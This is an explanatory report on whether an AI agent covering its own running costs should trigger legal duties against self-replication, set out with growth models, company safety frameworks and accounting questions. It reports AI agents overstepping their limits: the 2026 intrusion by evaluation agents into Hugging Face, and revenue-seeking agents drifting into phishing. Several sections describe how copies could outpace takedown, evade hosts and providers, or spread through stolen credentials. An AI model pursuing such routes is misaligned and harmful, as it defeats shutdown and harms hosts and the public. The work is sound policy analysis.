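# Net self-funding of AI agents as a legal threshold for dangerous replication

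## What the break-even test is and where it comes from

A break-even test is a legal test of whether an AI agent's revenue covers its running costs over a stated period. Lawmakers who want to stop AI systems from spreading on their own need a legal threshold, and this test is one candidate, mainly because the more obvious wording works badly. A ban on AI systems copying themselves, read literally, would cover ordinary cloud services, which start and stop copies of AI systems all day long.

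An agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. It browses websites, writes and runs code, sends messages and, if someone has given it the means, spends money. It relies on a trained model, usually a large language model, and each step requires inference, which means running the model to produce output. Providers usually bill for inference by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The rest of the agent (its program, files and memory of earlier work) also needs a computer, and renting space on one is called hosting. The hosting software starts more instances of the agent when customer demand rises and shuts down the extra ones when it falls, without a person approving each start. An agent with a large job may also launch instances of itself to handle parts of it. A company that uses agents to answer customer complaints could create thousands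 of copies in a morning, and each would be an offence under the literal ban.

Drafters can try to fix this by narrowing the word "copy", for instance to a separately running instance that can carry on if the original stops. That helps a little, though many cloud instances fit the description, and people disagree about what should count. The break-even test looks instead at who pays. The complaint-answering agents have a sponsor, meaning a person or organisation that pays an agent's costs or supplies its accounts and computing. If the company goes bankrupt or loses interest, every copy stops when the bills go unpaid. An agent that earns enough to cover its own costs would not stop for that reason. Such an agent is self-funding, meaning that it passes the break-even test without money or free resources from a sponsor.

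### The inequality and the four levels

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put the condition into the form that is easiest to turn into a rule. Their subject is a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by getting and spending its own resources, with no continuing human part in its operation. Such a system would act without real-time oversight, support itself "without a fixed human sponsor", move or copy itself between computers so that no single party could easily shut it down, and change its behaviour as conditions changed. Money enters with the second of these properties. An agent funds itself, on their account, when

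$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq I + T + H + F + W.$$

$R$ is the agent's total revenue over a chosen period, and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is its expected value, the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The right side contains the costs over the same period: inference ($I$), outside tools and paid interfaces to other models ($T$), rented computing and storage ($H$), transaction fees ($F$), and money wasted on failures and repeated attempts ($W$). The inequality holds when the expected surplus, meaning revenue minus running costs, is at least zero.

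Anyone writing this test into a statute would have to settle several questions that a research paper can leave open. The test uses an expected value, but an auditor's records show what the agent actually earned, and an agent that would fail on average can pass in one lucky week. Qu and colleagues mention a day or a week as possible horizons without choosing between them. The choice matters because they also argue, against sceptics who think self-sufficiency too hard, that an agent need only be profitable in a narrow line of work or some of the time. The cost terms also overlap. A provider's monthly inference bill already includes failed attempts, so an accountant who filled in each term separately from the invoices could count the same tokens twice.

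A bigger gap is that the inequality has no term for gifts. An agent on a donated server has no hosting cost, so it passes the test more easily than an identical agent that pays rent, even though only the first depends on someone's goodwill. Qu and colleagues address sponsorship elsewhere, in a four-level scale that runs from ordinary software agents to fully independent ones.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who pays | What it takes to stop it |
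|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Uses tools and carries out long tasks under supervision | A sponsor, who supplies accounts, computing and means of payment | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds money, buys its own services and covers its costs | The agent | Shutting down the host or account on which it depends |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts new instances elsewhere, passes on keys and memory, and resumes work | The agent and its copies | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
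| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code, and tests the changes | The agent and its copies | The same, against a target that changes its tactics |

Self-funding is level 2, and persistence through copies comes only at level 3. A level 2 agent may have plenty of money, but it still runs in one place, where the hosting company can switch it off. It reaches level 3 by spending. Once its savings exceed the price of setting up another instance, the agent rents a second machine and transfers its code and settings, creating a copy that can earn money and copy itself in turn. Qu and colleagues call this reproduction, as distinct from mere scaling, and the distinction fairly describes what separates the worrying case from the complaint-answering company. From then on, the lineage matters, meaning the agent and all copies descended from it. The lineage persists if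 new working instances come online faster than people take them down ($\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$).

A legal threshold at break-even would apply early. It would cover agents that have money but no copies, and that one email to a hosting provider could still stop. The law could act while acting is easy, but it would also burden agents that have done nothing wrong. Whether the early timing is good or bad depends on what the threshold is for.

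The order of the levels is also less fixed than the ladder suggests. Each level includes the ones below it, so by definition an agent must cover its own costs before it can reach level 3. In practice, a hobbyist could pay for an agent to spread itself over ten cloud accounts. That agent would have something like the persistence of level 3 with the finances of level 1, and a break-even test would not cover it while the hobbyist kept paying.

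Qu and colleagues use the break-even inequality to describe a stage, and they neither propose a ban at that point nor name a law that depends on it. They would prefer to give courts a way to freeze or seize an agent's funds, keep some liability on the people who enable or profit from the agent, and have providers watch for unusual automated purchases of computing. They also point out that AI research lacks benchmarks that measure an agent's revenue and costs together. Most tests record whether the agent finished the task, but an agent can finish a task and still lose money on it. Published benchmark scores will therefore usually lack either the revenue or the cost figure that a break-even test needs.

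### Earlier thresholds for replication

The money condition is older than the formula. In 2023, evaluators who test AI models for dangerous abilities were trying to define when a system could sustain itself without its makers. The ability they had in mind was autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which means gaining resources, making copies of itself and adjusting to obstacles without human help.

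One version of the ARA threshold is a thought experiment. Someone places a system in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a machine on which it can write and run code, a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the software around them, and a modest sum of money. The system crosses the threshold if, in favourable circumstances, it can fund and create replicas of itself and become plausibly hard to shut down. It must first make more money than it spends on its own upkeep and computing, whether through contract work or cybercrime. It must then buy more computing power, install itself there, fix whatever breaks, adapt to about a year of ordinary changes in the websites and services around it, and end up with replicas that have roughly the resources it started with.

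ARA requires a surplus, as well as skill at installation and repair. An agent that exactly covers its costs satisfies Qu and colleagues' inequality but has nothing left over to set up a copy.

The ARA evaluation is also a different kind of test from a break-even test. Nobody can check in a laboratory whether a system would escape the police or amass a fortune, so the evaluators planned to break the ability into tasks that a laboratory can run. The easy ones, which nearly any ARA-capable system should manage, included opening an email account and a cloud account, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and installing a small language model on a rented server. Harder ones included building a booking website to the specification of a freelance job worth about $2,000, and obtaining a simulated student's password with a deceptive email. The results are evidence of what a model could do if someone let it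 loose. Evaluators can collect this evidence before any harm occurs, but they need a good deal of judgment to decide whether the tasks are hard enough. A break-even test is closer to bookkeeping, but its evidence comes later because it needs the accounts of a particular agent that is already running.

AI companies adopted the capability version. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, was built around "critical capability levels", points at which a model might pose heightened risk unless the company added safeguards. Autonomy level 1 covered a model that could expand its effective capacity in the world by acquiring resources on its own and using them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google DeepMind reasoned that such a model might be put to harmful use in many ways, and that a shortage of resources would not limit the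 scale of that use.

Google DeepMind set no profit condition, though the words "sustain" and "rents" come close to requiring solvency, since rent is due every month. A model that persuaded a wealthy admirer to make a large donation and spent it on servers would arguably have acquired resources and sustained copies, at least until the money ran out. Under a break-even test, the same model would fail unless the donation counted as revenue. The 2024 level also focused on copying and treated money as a means to it, whereas a break-even test focuses on money.

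By the end of 2024, the replication idea was already becoming less prominent in some of the wider discussion. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six abilities that should trigger costly precautions if a model acquires them. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber operations, one is persuasion, and one is the automation of AI research. Neither self-funding nor self-replication is on the list. This is a little surprising, because the paper's autonomy domain covers models that might make or amass substantial resources "without humans in the loop", which nearly describes a self-funding agent. Yet the only ability listed in that domain is AI research and development.

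Karnofsky's selection criteria partly explain the omission. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, and dropped some candidates where another tripwire could serve as a proxy or early warning. An agent that clears a few hundred dollars a month is nowhere near that scale. The criteria suit decisions about whether to hold back a frontier model, where the precautions may be enormously expensive. A legal duty such as registering an agent or naming a responsible owner costs far less, and could be worth imposing at a much lower level of danger. The omission is therefore evidence against using self-funding as a catastrophe threshold, but weaker evidence against using it as a trigger for lighter duties.

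### What the company frameworks do now

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' published policies of this general type in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to publish relatively detailed ones, and all three have addressed replication at some point. None now uses replication as a threshold that by itself triggers stronger safeguards.

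Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy level from the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and version 3.1 (2026) does not restore it. A level for stealth and situational awareness roughly takes its place. A model reaches this level when it understands its own deployment and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The framework mentions copying only where Google DeepMind notes that the security measures protecting model weights from theft also guard against a model exfiltrating itself, that is, moving its own weights off the company's computers. It does not discuss how the model would pay to run afterwards.

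OpenAI still uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" but now ranks it lower. It is not among the three "Tracked Categories" of capability on which the company concentrates its work under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* classifies it as a "Research Category", an area that could pose risks of severe harm but does not yet meet the criteria for tracking, and for which the company is still working out threat models and better evaluations. Nuclear and radiological risks have the same status, so the label does not mean that OpenAI considers the subject trivial. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, in a document published to show how its practices fit California's and the European Union's new rules (OpenAI, 2026).

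Anthropic's case is the most informative because the company recorded why it changed its threshold. The first edition of its policy, from September 2023, treated ARA as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which led to more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically raise the safety standard. In the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities, at the levels first considered, did not call for the next tier of safeguards. The version in force from July 2026 has no replication threshold, only four others: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development.

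This is evidence against the view that an agent is dangerous just because it can pay for its own copies. The companies that build the models took that idea seriously, wrote it down as a trigger, and then backed away from it. But the evidence is limited, because the frameworks only govern what a company does with its own models, such as how tightly it guards the weights and what it checks before release. A self-funding agent may well run on a model that anyone can download, on a server that no AI company controls, years after the safety decisions about that model were made. A company can reasonably decide that replication is the wrong trigger for tightening security around its weights, and a legislature can still decide that someone should be legally responsible for self-funding agents.

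Current frameworks already include cost conditions, which gives drafters a useful precedent. Anthropic would consider its research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Google DeepMind has a level for models that can fully automate the work of any of its teams improving AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Karnofsky's research tripwire has a similar clause. In each case, the cost condition distinguishes a demonstration from a capability that would change how people behave, since no one would replace a researcher with a model that cost a thousand times the salary. The break-even condition does the same for replication, because an agent that can copy itself only at a loss needs someone, or some store of savings, to cover the difference.

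The comparison is easier for the companies, however, because they are comparing the cost of a machine with the cost of a human team, and they have both the payroll and the computing bills. A regulator faced with a stray agent must find out what it earns, possibly from customers who do not know they are dealing with an AI agent, and what it spends with providers in several countries.

### Red lines that turn on human approval

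Most international proposals on self-replication focus on whether humans have approved it, rather than on whether the AI can fund itself. In March 2024, Chinese and Western AI scientists agreed on a set of red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. Under one of them, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its examples of possible prohibitions include AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

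One rule in this spirit is an approval test, under which a responsible human must have authorised each act of copying. It needs no financial records, and it addresses what many people find alarming about self-replication, which is that nobody decided on it. But the drafting problem returns, because the rule must define what counts as approval. The engineer at the complaint-answering company has told the hosting software to start up to five thousand instances when demand requires. If that standing instruction counts as explicit approval, then presumably so does a hobbyist's instruction to an agent to copy itself wherever it can. If it does not count, the company needs a human to approve each instance, and the ban is nearly as broad as the literal one. Another difficulty is that both red lines are worded in terms of what a system is able to do, and most agents that can write code and have a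 cloud password are able to start another instance of themselves, whether or not they ever do.

The approval rule and the break-even test can give opposite results in cases that matter for policy. An agent that secretly copies itself onto its sponsor's servers and earns nothing breaks the approval rule at once but never comes near break-even. An agent that supports itself by selling translations, and whose owner knowingly approves every new copy, satisfies the approval rule but meets the break-even threshold. The owner may be perfectly responsible, but if they die or walk away, the approvals stop while the agent keeps earning, and the approval rule no longer applies to anyone.

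## What the test is meant to catch

The argument for a break-even threshold is that a sponsored agent stops when its sponsor stops paying, while a self-funding agent keeps running and can spend any surplus on copies, which make it harder to shut down. Once an agent has made one copy, anyone who wants to stop it must find two machines, probably at two companies, and shut down both before the one still running starts a replacement. With fifty copies, missing one machine is enough to let the agent spread again. A break-even test measures only whether an agent still needs a sponsor. Drafters who use it assume that self-funding agents will go on to earn a surplus, copy themselves and become hard to shut down often enough to justify intervening early.

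### An invented agent and its copies

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a particular agent, and this one is invented. It does small online jobs for many customers, takes payment into an account it controls, and pays its own bills. Every month looks the same:

| Item | Dollars per month |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,500 |
| Inference | 700 |
| Tools and accounts | 150 |
| Hosting | 100 |
| Payment fees | 50 |
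| Failed attempts and retries | 200 |
| Total running costs | 1,200 |
| Surplus | 300 |

The inference line covers only successful work, so that no token is counted twice. Starting a copy costs $900, for new accounts, deposits and setup. The generous assumption here is that each copy earns and spends the same amounts from its first day, and that the whole surplus is spent on more copies.

After three months, the hypothetical agent has $900 and buys a copy of itself. If every agent does the same every three months and nobody removes any, there are four agents after six months, eight after nine and 16 after a year.

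Copies that share their money grow faster, because no copy's savings sit idle while it works towards $900. With a common account, the invented lineage reaches 16 copies in the eleventh month and 22 by the end of the year. Qu and colleagues consider a shared wallet, separate wallets for each copy, and a mixed version in which copies pay the developer a share of their surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A developer who took half of every surplus would halve the growth rate, and one who controlled the shared wallet could stop growth by emptying it.

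With pooled money, each copy funds a third of a new copy per month, since $300 is a third of $900. This gives a simple condition for growth. If $r$ is the removal rate, meaning the share of running copies that someone shuts down each month, then

$$\text{monthly growth per copy} = \frac{300}{900} - r.$$

Suppose 30 copies of the invented agent earn a combined surplus of $9,000 and buy ten more, but by the end of the month the authorities have shut down 12 of the original 30. The lineage has shrunk to 28 copies, although every copy made a profit. Any removal rate above one third a month would eventually eliminate the lineage.

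This is Qu and colleagues' condition that copies must start faster than people take them down, with the cost of starting a copy included. A copy must survive for three months on average, which is how long it takes to pay for its replacement. Besides hunting for machines, a government could therefore make copies more expensive to start. If identity checks at hosting companies raised the cost to $1,800, the critical removal rate would fall to one sixth. Break-even accounts contain neither the cost of starting a copy nor the rate of removal, so an inspector could not tell from them whether a lineage was growing.

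The steady removal rate is the least realistic assumption here. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model AI lineages that use revenue, among other resources, to finance further instances, with particular attention to failures that hit a whole lineage at once. Such failures are possible because copies may share model weights, a hosting company or a power supply. For the invented lineage, a removal rate of 10% a month would permit fast growth if it meant losing one copy in ten each month. If it instead meant a 10% chance each month that the model provider cut off every copy on the same day, the average removal rate would be the same, but the lineage would have only a 28% chance of surviving a year.

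### When the customers run out

Sixteen copies need sixteen times as much work as one. Suppose customers will spend a total of $60,000 a month on what the hypothetical agent sells, and the copies share this equally once there are enough of them to serve everyone.

| Copies | Revenue per copy | Surplus per copy | Combined surplus | New copies it could buy that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1,500 | $300 | $6,000 | 6 |
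| 40 | $1,500 | $300 | $12,000 | 13 |
| 45 | $1,333 | $133 | $6,000 | 6 |
| 50 | $1,200 | $0 | $0 | 0 |

Up to 40 copies, there is enough work for all. After that, each new copy takes customers from the others, and at 50 copies each one earns exactly what it costs to run. (A lineage that spent its whole surplus at 40 copies would overshoot to 53, each losing about $68 a month until a few ran out of money.) So the surplus that made the invented agent worrying when it was alone is gone when the population is largest. An auditor who tested the agents then would find all 50 at the threshold, and a slightly bad month would put them all below it.

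The market limit also changes the effect of removing copies. When people shut some down, the rest have more customers each, earn a surplus again and buy replacements. The population settles where each copy's surplus just covers the cost of replacing lost copies, at $60{,}000 / (1{,}200 + 900r)$ copies, where $r$ is the monthly removal rate. Removing 10% a month leaves about 46 copies, and removing 30% still leaves about 41. Above one third, the population collapses. Enforcement would therefore appear to have little effect until it was almost sufficient, which could make its funding hard to justify.

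The economist Robin Hanson gave the general reason to expect earnings to fall this way in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He considered "uploads", software models of particular human brains that could do the person's job and be copied like files. In his example, an upload works as a contract lawyer and is neutral about whether more people like her exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if the copy's wages would be enough to make its life worth living. She keeps agreeing to more copies on the same condition until the wages of contract lawyers have fallen to the lowest income she would accept. Most uploads may find this a horrible way to live and refuse, but a few who accept can fill the market, and a large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

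An AI agent may not need any income beyond its running costs, here $1,200 a month, so those costs are roughly its wage floor. The floor rises if someone has to recover the cost of starting each copy. Hanson later told Gizmodo that wages would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus any extra needed to attract a second competitor. For the invented agent, an investor who expected each copy to last 18 months would want $50 a month towards the $900 start-up cost. Such investors would stop at 48 copies, each earning $1,250 a month. Agents that copied themselves whenever they had the money would continue to 50.

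Two further parts of Hanson's argument, credit and restraint, matter for a legal test. An upload's copy can begin life in debt if its expected wages will cover the loan, and so could an agent whose operator or lender believed the figures. Growth would then depend on expected surplus, and could be much faster than the surplus recorded in the accounts would support. Hanson also thought some families of copies would decide centrally how many to make, to keep prices up. The invented lineage's total profit peaks at $12,000 a month with 40 copies, and a single controller interested in profit would stop there. That lineage would pass a break-even test easily, while a larger one that had kept copying without such restraint would barely pass.

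Hanson's result depends on copies being good substitutes for each other and for whoever did the work before. Bryan Caplan, another economist, wrote on Econlib that he had come to agree almost completely with Hanson about wages, citing cheap machines that are nearly perfect substitutes. Wages may also take a while to start falling. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first raise human wages by making people more productive, and substitution dominates only later. An agent with a good reputation or an unusual skill might keep its price up for some time.

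Competition can also come from outside the lineage. Companies already rent computing and run agents for profit, and they can undercut a stray agent that pays retail prices. If they pushed down the price of the invented agent's work by 20%, the agent would just cover its costs, even with no copies. Such competition limits runaway growth without a regulator, but only among agents that earn money through ordinary trade, and thin margins make other ways of earning it more attractive. Qu and colleagues expect that an agent trying to maximise revenue may drift into spam, phishing or other illicit work if that pays better, even when nobody designed it to.

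### Can a lineage spread without breaking even?

An agent can spread without funding itself, at least for a while. A hobbyist might pay for it to spread across ten cloud accounts, but the help need not be so deliberate. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, discusses agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that turns a language model into a long-running agent. About 50 kilobytes of text files define a particular OpenClaw agent, including its instructions and character. To copy itself, the agent needs to upload those files to another server and install the freely available program there, while the model stays with its provider. Several hosting companies have free tiers that would suffice. Owners sometimes leave an agent with a credit card number or a browser logged in to a payment account, and some people might help an agent spread because it paid them,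 persuaded them, or appealed to their ideology.

The free hosting would save the invented agent only $100 of its $1,200 in costs, and most of the rest is inference, which someone still has to pay for. The essay's author accepts that such an agent would probably need to raise money over time, and mentions freelance work, scams, entertainment and asking for donations.

Savings can replace earnings too. Suppose a donor gives $32,100 to an agent with the same costs, and it never finds a customer. It can buy nine copies for $8,100 and run all ten agents for two months on the remaining $24,000. The invented lineage needed about ten months to grow that large on its earnings. The donor-funded lineage fails a break-even test the whole time, unless the donation counts as revenue, and shuts down when the money runs out. The measure that matters here is runway, or how long the lineage can keep running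 on the money it holds. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* noted that dividing a fixed sum among a hundred copies gives each a short runway but makes the lineage sturdier, since a thief who empties one wallet doesn't get the money in the other 99. Each copy then has its own chance of finding a source of income.

Subsidies and savings eventually run out, so they are exceptions of limited length. Theft is a more serious exception. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe a population of agents that grows by stealing access credentials or breaking into computers, and revenue appears nowhere in their equations. During each round of attempts, lasting a time $\tau$, the number of agents $N$ changes according to

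$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa p - \mu).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, $\kappa$ is the average number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and $\mu$ is the fraction of agents lost in each round. The population grows when $p$ exceeds $\mu/\kappa$. This condition has the same form as the one for the invented lineage, with break-ins in place of money.

Crawley and Tanaka then suppose that the agents cooperate, so that a larger group is more likely to succeed. In one of their examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, while growth requires a 20% success rate. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would therefore see the population decline. Doubling the group cuts its probability of failure by only about 2%, yet a population of more than about 463 agents would grow, even though the agents are no more capable individually.

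Adding copies therefore makes each of the invented agent's copies poorer, because they compete for customers, but it makes each of Crawley and Tanaka's agents more effective. Crawley and Tanaka's assumptions favour growth, since computers to break into never become scarce and a larger group is no easier to detect. They do not show that any present population is near such a threshold, and they note that OpenAI's published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. Even the possibility is a problem for the break-even test, because the fastest-growing lineage may sell nothing, and the test would miss it unless the law assigned a monetary value to what it stole.

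### Profitable agents that pose little danger

Most software that pays for itself is harmless. A bot might sell tide tables to fishermen for two dollars a month, run on one rented server, and make a small profit for years. Its owner probably takes the profit out, which leaves the bot no money to spend, but a break-even test would count the surplus anyway. The test also doesn't check whether the bot can rent a server or has any instruction or tendency to copy itself, and the bot would need both to replicate even if it kept the money.

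Net self-funding also does not show how easily someone could shut the agent down. The hypothetical agent depends on a single host for three months, until it can afford a copy, and its copies may still have much in common. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists the hosting company, the model provider, the payment system and security flaws in the agent's own software as places to intervene. An agent could get around each of these, for example by moving to a distributed host, switching to a model that anyone can download, or using a new cryptocurrency token. It would need to be fairly competent to manage all of this, and being solvent does not prove that it could manage any of it.

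Noticing the agent may be harder than stopping it, because from outside a well-behaved agent looks like any other web service that sends requests to a language model. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which cause scams, phishing, spam, wasted computing and the expense of defending against them, but don't threaten civilisation. Harm of this kind can still be serious. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop the Emotet malware, but it was spreading again within a year.

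Lo and Zhao's model suggests a different reason to worry about independence. In the model, an instance can put all its resources into replicating or use some to do something useful for people. After a failure that hits the whole lineage, people can restore instances and may favour the useful ones. Natural selection therefore preserves some useful behaviour, but only while the lineage has trouble restoring itself. Suppose such failures occur in 2% of cycles, useful behaviour takes a tenth of an instance's resources, and people recognise it perfectly but give no other reward. Under the model's formula, useful behaviour then disappears once the lineage's own capacity for restoration exceeds about a fifth of the human capacity.

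These results are theoretical and the numbers are illustrative, but they show that independence has more than one part. An agent may cover all its bills and still be unable to recover if its provider withdraws the model it runs on. An agent that lives by honest work also depends on people, because it has in effect replaced one sponsor with several hundred customers. No single customer can stop it, but it has to keep selling something customers want. A lineage that lives by theft doesn't depend on customers, yet it can fail the break-even test.

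### Is ARA a danger or a marker of other dangers?

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) argues that researchers are neglecting this risk, that a point of no return is approaching, and that a nonproliferation treaty should be among the first priorities. Some of the people who worry most about AI doubt that autonomous replication is a danger worth its own threshold. Segerie's reasoning starts from something close to a break-even test. If a suitable processor rents for a dollar an hour, an AI system passes if it can earn that much continuously and without help. Copies of a system that passes would multiply, and selection would favour those best at surviving. Even if their number levelled off, they could be as hard to eradicate as an endemic virus. Segerie was less afraid of the first such systems than of what their descendants would become.

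Sceptics think this overrates the danger from AI agents that escape human control. Such agents would have to operate on the margins of society, hide from the people trying to shut them down, and keep up with AI companies that have vastly more computing power. The more they spend, the more visible they become to the police and to the firms they pay. Meanwhile, companies are deliberately giving millions of other AI agents access to sensitive systems, including those that build the next generation of models. On this view, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) was mainly a convenient marker of more dangerous abilities. It was much easier to test whether a model could open accounts and set up servers than whether it could subvert an important institution, and the two abilities were likely to improve together.

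An incident in 2026 supports the sceptics. Lo and Zhao recount that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI capability evaluation took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was sponsoring these agents by running the evaluation, so they didn't need to earn money or buy a server to do harm, and a break-even test would have had nothing to measure.

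Defenders of ARA reply first that replication takes only the skills of a decent software engineer, so a system that cannot manage it probably cannot do anything much worse on its own, and it is reassuring when a system fails an ARA evaluation. Sceptics can accept this and point out that passing then means little, because renting a server is much easier than expert hacking. The defenders' second reply is that if governments decided to slow AI development because it had become too dangerous, companies would have to comply, but agents at large might not. A government strong enough to impose the slowdown could presumably restrict the agents too, though that might be harder, since powerful processors are scattered around the world and some firms rent them out without checking who the customer is. Neither side has much evidence about how such an attempt would go.

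A failed break-even test is not reassuring in the way a failed ARA evaluation is. ARA evaluators test what a model can do under favourable laboratory conditions. An agent in the market may lose money because its model is weak, but also because it sells something nobody wants or uses the best model available for work a cheap one could do. And a profitable agent like the tide-table bot may be only a simple script with loyal subscribers. Profit depends on the business as much as on the model, so it is a poor marker of dangerous ability. The case for the test has to rest on the problem of stray agents themselves, and on the fraud, spam and clean-up costs they can leave behind with no owner to pay for them.

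## Deciding whose accounts to keep and what counts as revenue

To determine whether a stray agent covers its own costs, an auditor must first decide whose accounts to keep. The choice hardly matters while the agent is one program with one source of money. Once it has copied itself, the auditor could keep accounts for one running instance, one wallet, the whole lineage, or everything the operator owns, and these choices can lead to opposite conclusions for the same month. The auditor must then decide which incoming money counts as revenue. The inequality that Qu and colleagues proposed doesn't specify whose accounts to use or what counts as revenue, since it defines $R$ only as "total revenue".

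### Automaton, an agent that stops when it cannot pay

One real example is *Automaton*, an open-source agent from Conway Research that the developer Sigil Wen announced in February 2026. When someone first runs it, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet (a pair of digital keys that controls money on a public ledger without a bank) and asks its creator for a name and a first instruction. From then on, it pays for inference and server time out of its own balance. It buys these from Conway Cloud, the project's own marketplace, which takes stablecoins (cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar). Christopher (2026) writes in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that an agent needs no account or identity check to buy there, though he thought it still unproven that the service could deliver at any meaningful scale.

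An automaton spends less as its balance falls. With a healthy balance, it uses a frontier model and checks often for work. When the balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops nonessential tasks. In the next tier, "critical", it uses as little inference as possible and looks for any way to earn revenue, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

These tiers mean that an agent's break-even point can change. Suppose the invented agent worked this way and its revenue fell from $1,500 to $1,000 a month. At its usual costs of $1,200, it would lose $200 a month and fail the test. If it switched to a cheaper model when it had nearly run out of money, cutting its inference bill from $700 to $400, and its customers didn't mind the difference, it would make $100 a month and pass.

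The stop at zero looks like a break-even test but measures savings. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a cryptocurrency that would buy a stable amount of computing, has a simple equation for the money an agent holds:

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + R_t - K_t.$$

Here $T_t$ is the balance at the start of a period, $R_t$ is revenue during it and $K_t$ is operating cost. An automaton stops when $T$ reaches zero, but the break-even test compares only $R$ with $K$. An automaton with no customers could therefore keep running on a donation while failing the test every month, like the donor-funded lineage in the previous section. A profitable automaton whose customers paid late could pass the test and still run out of money. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a purer case, an agent on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) whose protocol deducts a charge from the agent's account every cycle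 and blocks the cycle if too little is left. The part in which the agent earns money is "not yet realised".

Conway Research writes that an automaton can survive only by doing honest work that others voluntarily pay for. The stopping rule does not enforce this, because it depends only on the balance, which the creator can raise with a one-line "fund" command. The wallet can also miss costs, such as the cost of hosting that the creator supplies. In *Sandbox auto-provision*, the developer vladimirwashere (2026) pointed out that if nobody had configured a sandbox, meaning a separate rented machine, the program ran everything on the computer where the creator had started it, and proposed a change that would set up a sandbox automatically.

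A successful automaton can copy itself. It starts a new sandbox, funds a new wallet for the child, writes the child's first instruction and lets it run. The program tracks the lineage, which would help an auditor, but each child has its own wallet and stops when that wallet is empty.

### One lineage, several sets of accounts

The choice of unit matters most when some copies do better than others. Suppose the invented lineage has ten copies, each costing $1,200 a month. Four have found good customers and earn $3,000 a month each, while the other six earn $500. Together they earn $15,000 a month and cost $12,000. The developer also owns a consultancy that loses $5,000 a month.

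| Accounts kept for | Result for the month |
|---|---|
| Each running instance | Four copies pass with $1,800 each; six fail, losing $700 each |
| Each wallet, if every copy has its own | The same |
| Each wallet, if all copies share one | The single wallet passes with $3,000 |
| The lineage | Passes with $3,000 |
| The developer's whole business | Fails, losing $2,000 |

A running instance is easy to define but is a poor unit for accounts. An agent with a large job may launch helpers and collect the payment through one instance. If that instance receives $1,500 and has $200 in costs, it counts as self-funding, even if the helpers cost another $1,400 and the job as a whole lost money. An operator who replaces every instance weekly would never have one with a full month of accounts. Splitting up a lineage cannot hide a surplus completely, because if the lineage makes money overall, at least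 one instance must too, provided that the accounts include every cost and receipt. But the operator could assign all the profit to one of ten instances and register only that one, leaving the other nine outside the law.

A wallet is a convenient source of records for an auditor because its payments are already on a public ledger, but it doesn't reliably show which accounts belong to an agent. In Automaton, the wallet is also the agent's identity, so the two match. They need not match in other designs, since creating another wallet costs almost nothing. Some agents will have no wallet at all, because software can also use ordinary bank and card services. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points this out, and also rejects the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, since whoever administers the agent's server can still switch it off.

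Qu and colleagues' three wallet arrangements show how unreliable wallet accounts can be as a guide to which copies can support themselves. With independent wallets, the four good earners in the example continue and the six poor ones run out of money, so the accounts predict fairly well which copies will last. With a shared wallet, the good earners support the others, and the accounts no longer show which copies could manage alone. In the third arrangement, each copy keeps a private wallet and, once its balance passes a set level, sends part of its surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. If the developer takes half of each profitable copy's monthly surplus, the four earners pay it $3,600, which is more than the lineage's combined surplus of $3,000. If those payments count as costs, the lineage fails the self-funding test by $600.

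Payments to the developer out of a lineage's surplus shouldn't count as costs. They are more like dividends, because the copies could pay all their bills without making these payments. If the law let developers deduct them, any developer could keep a lineage below the threshold by taking out slightly more than its surplus, even though the lineage would be just as able to run without the developer.

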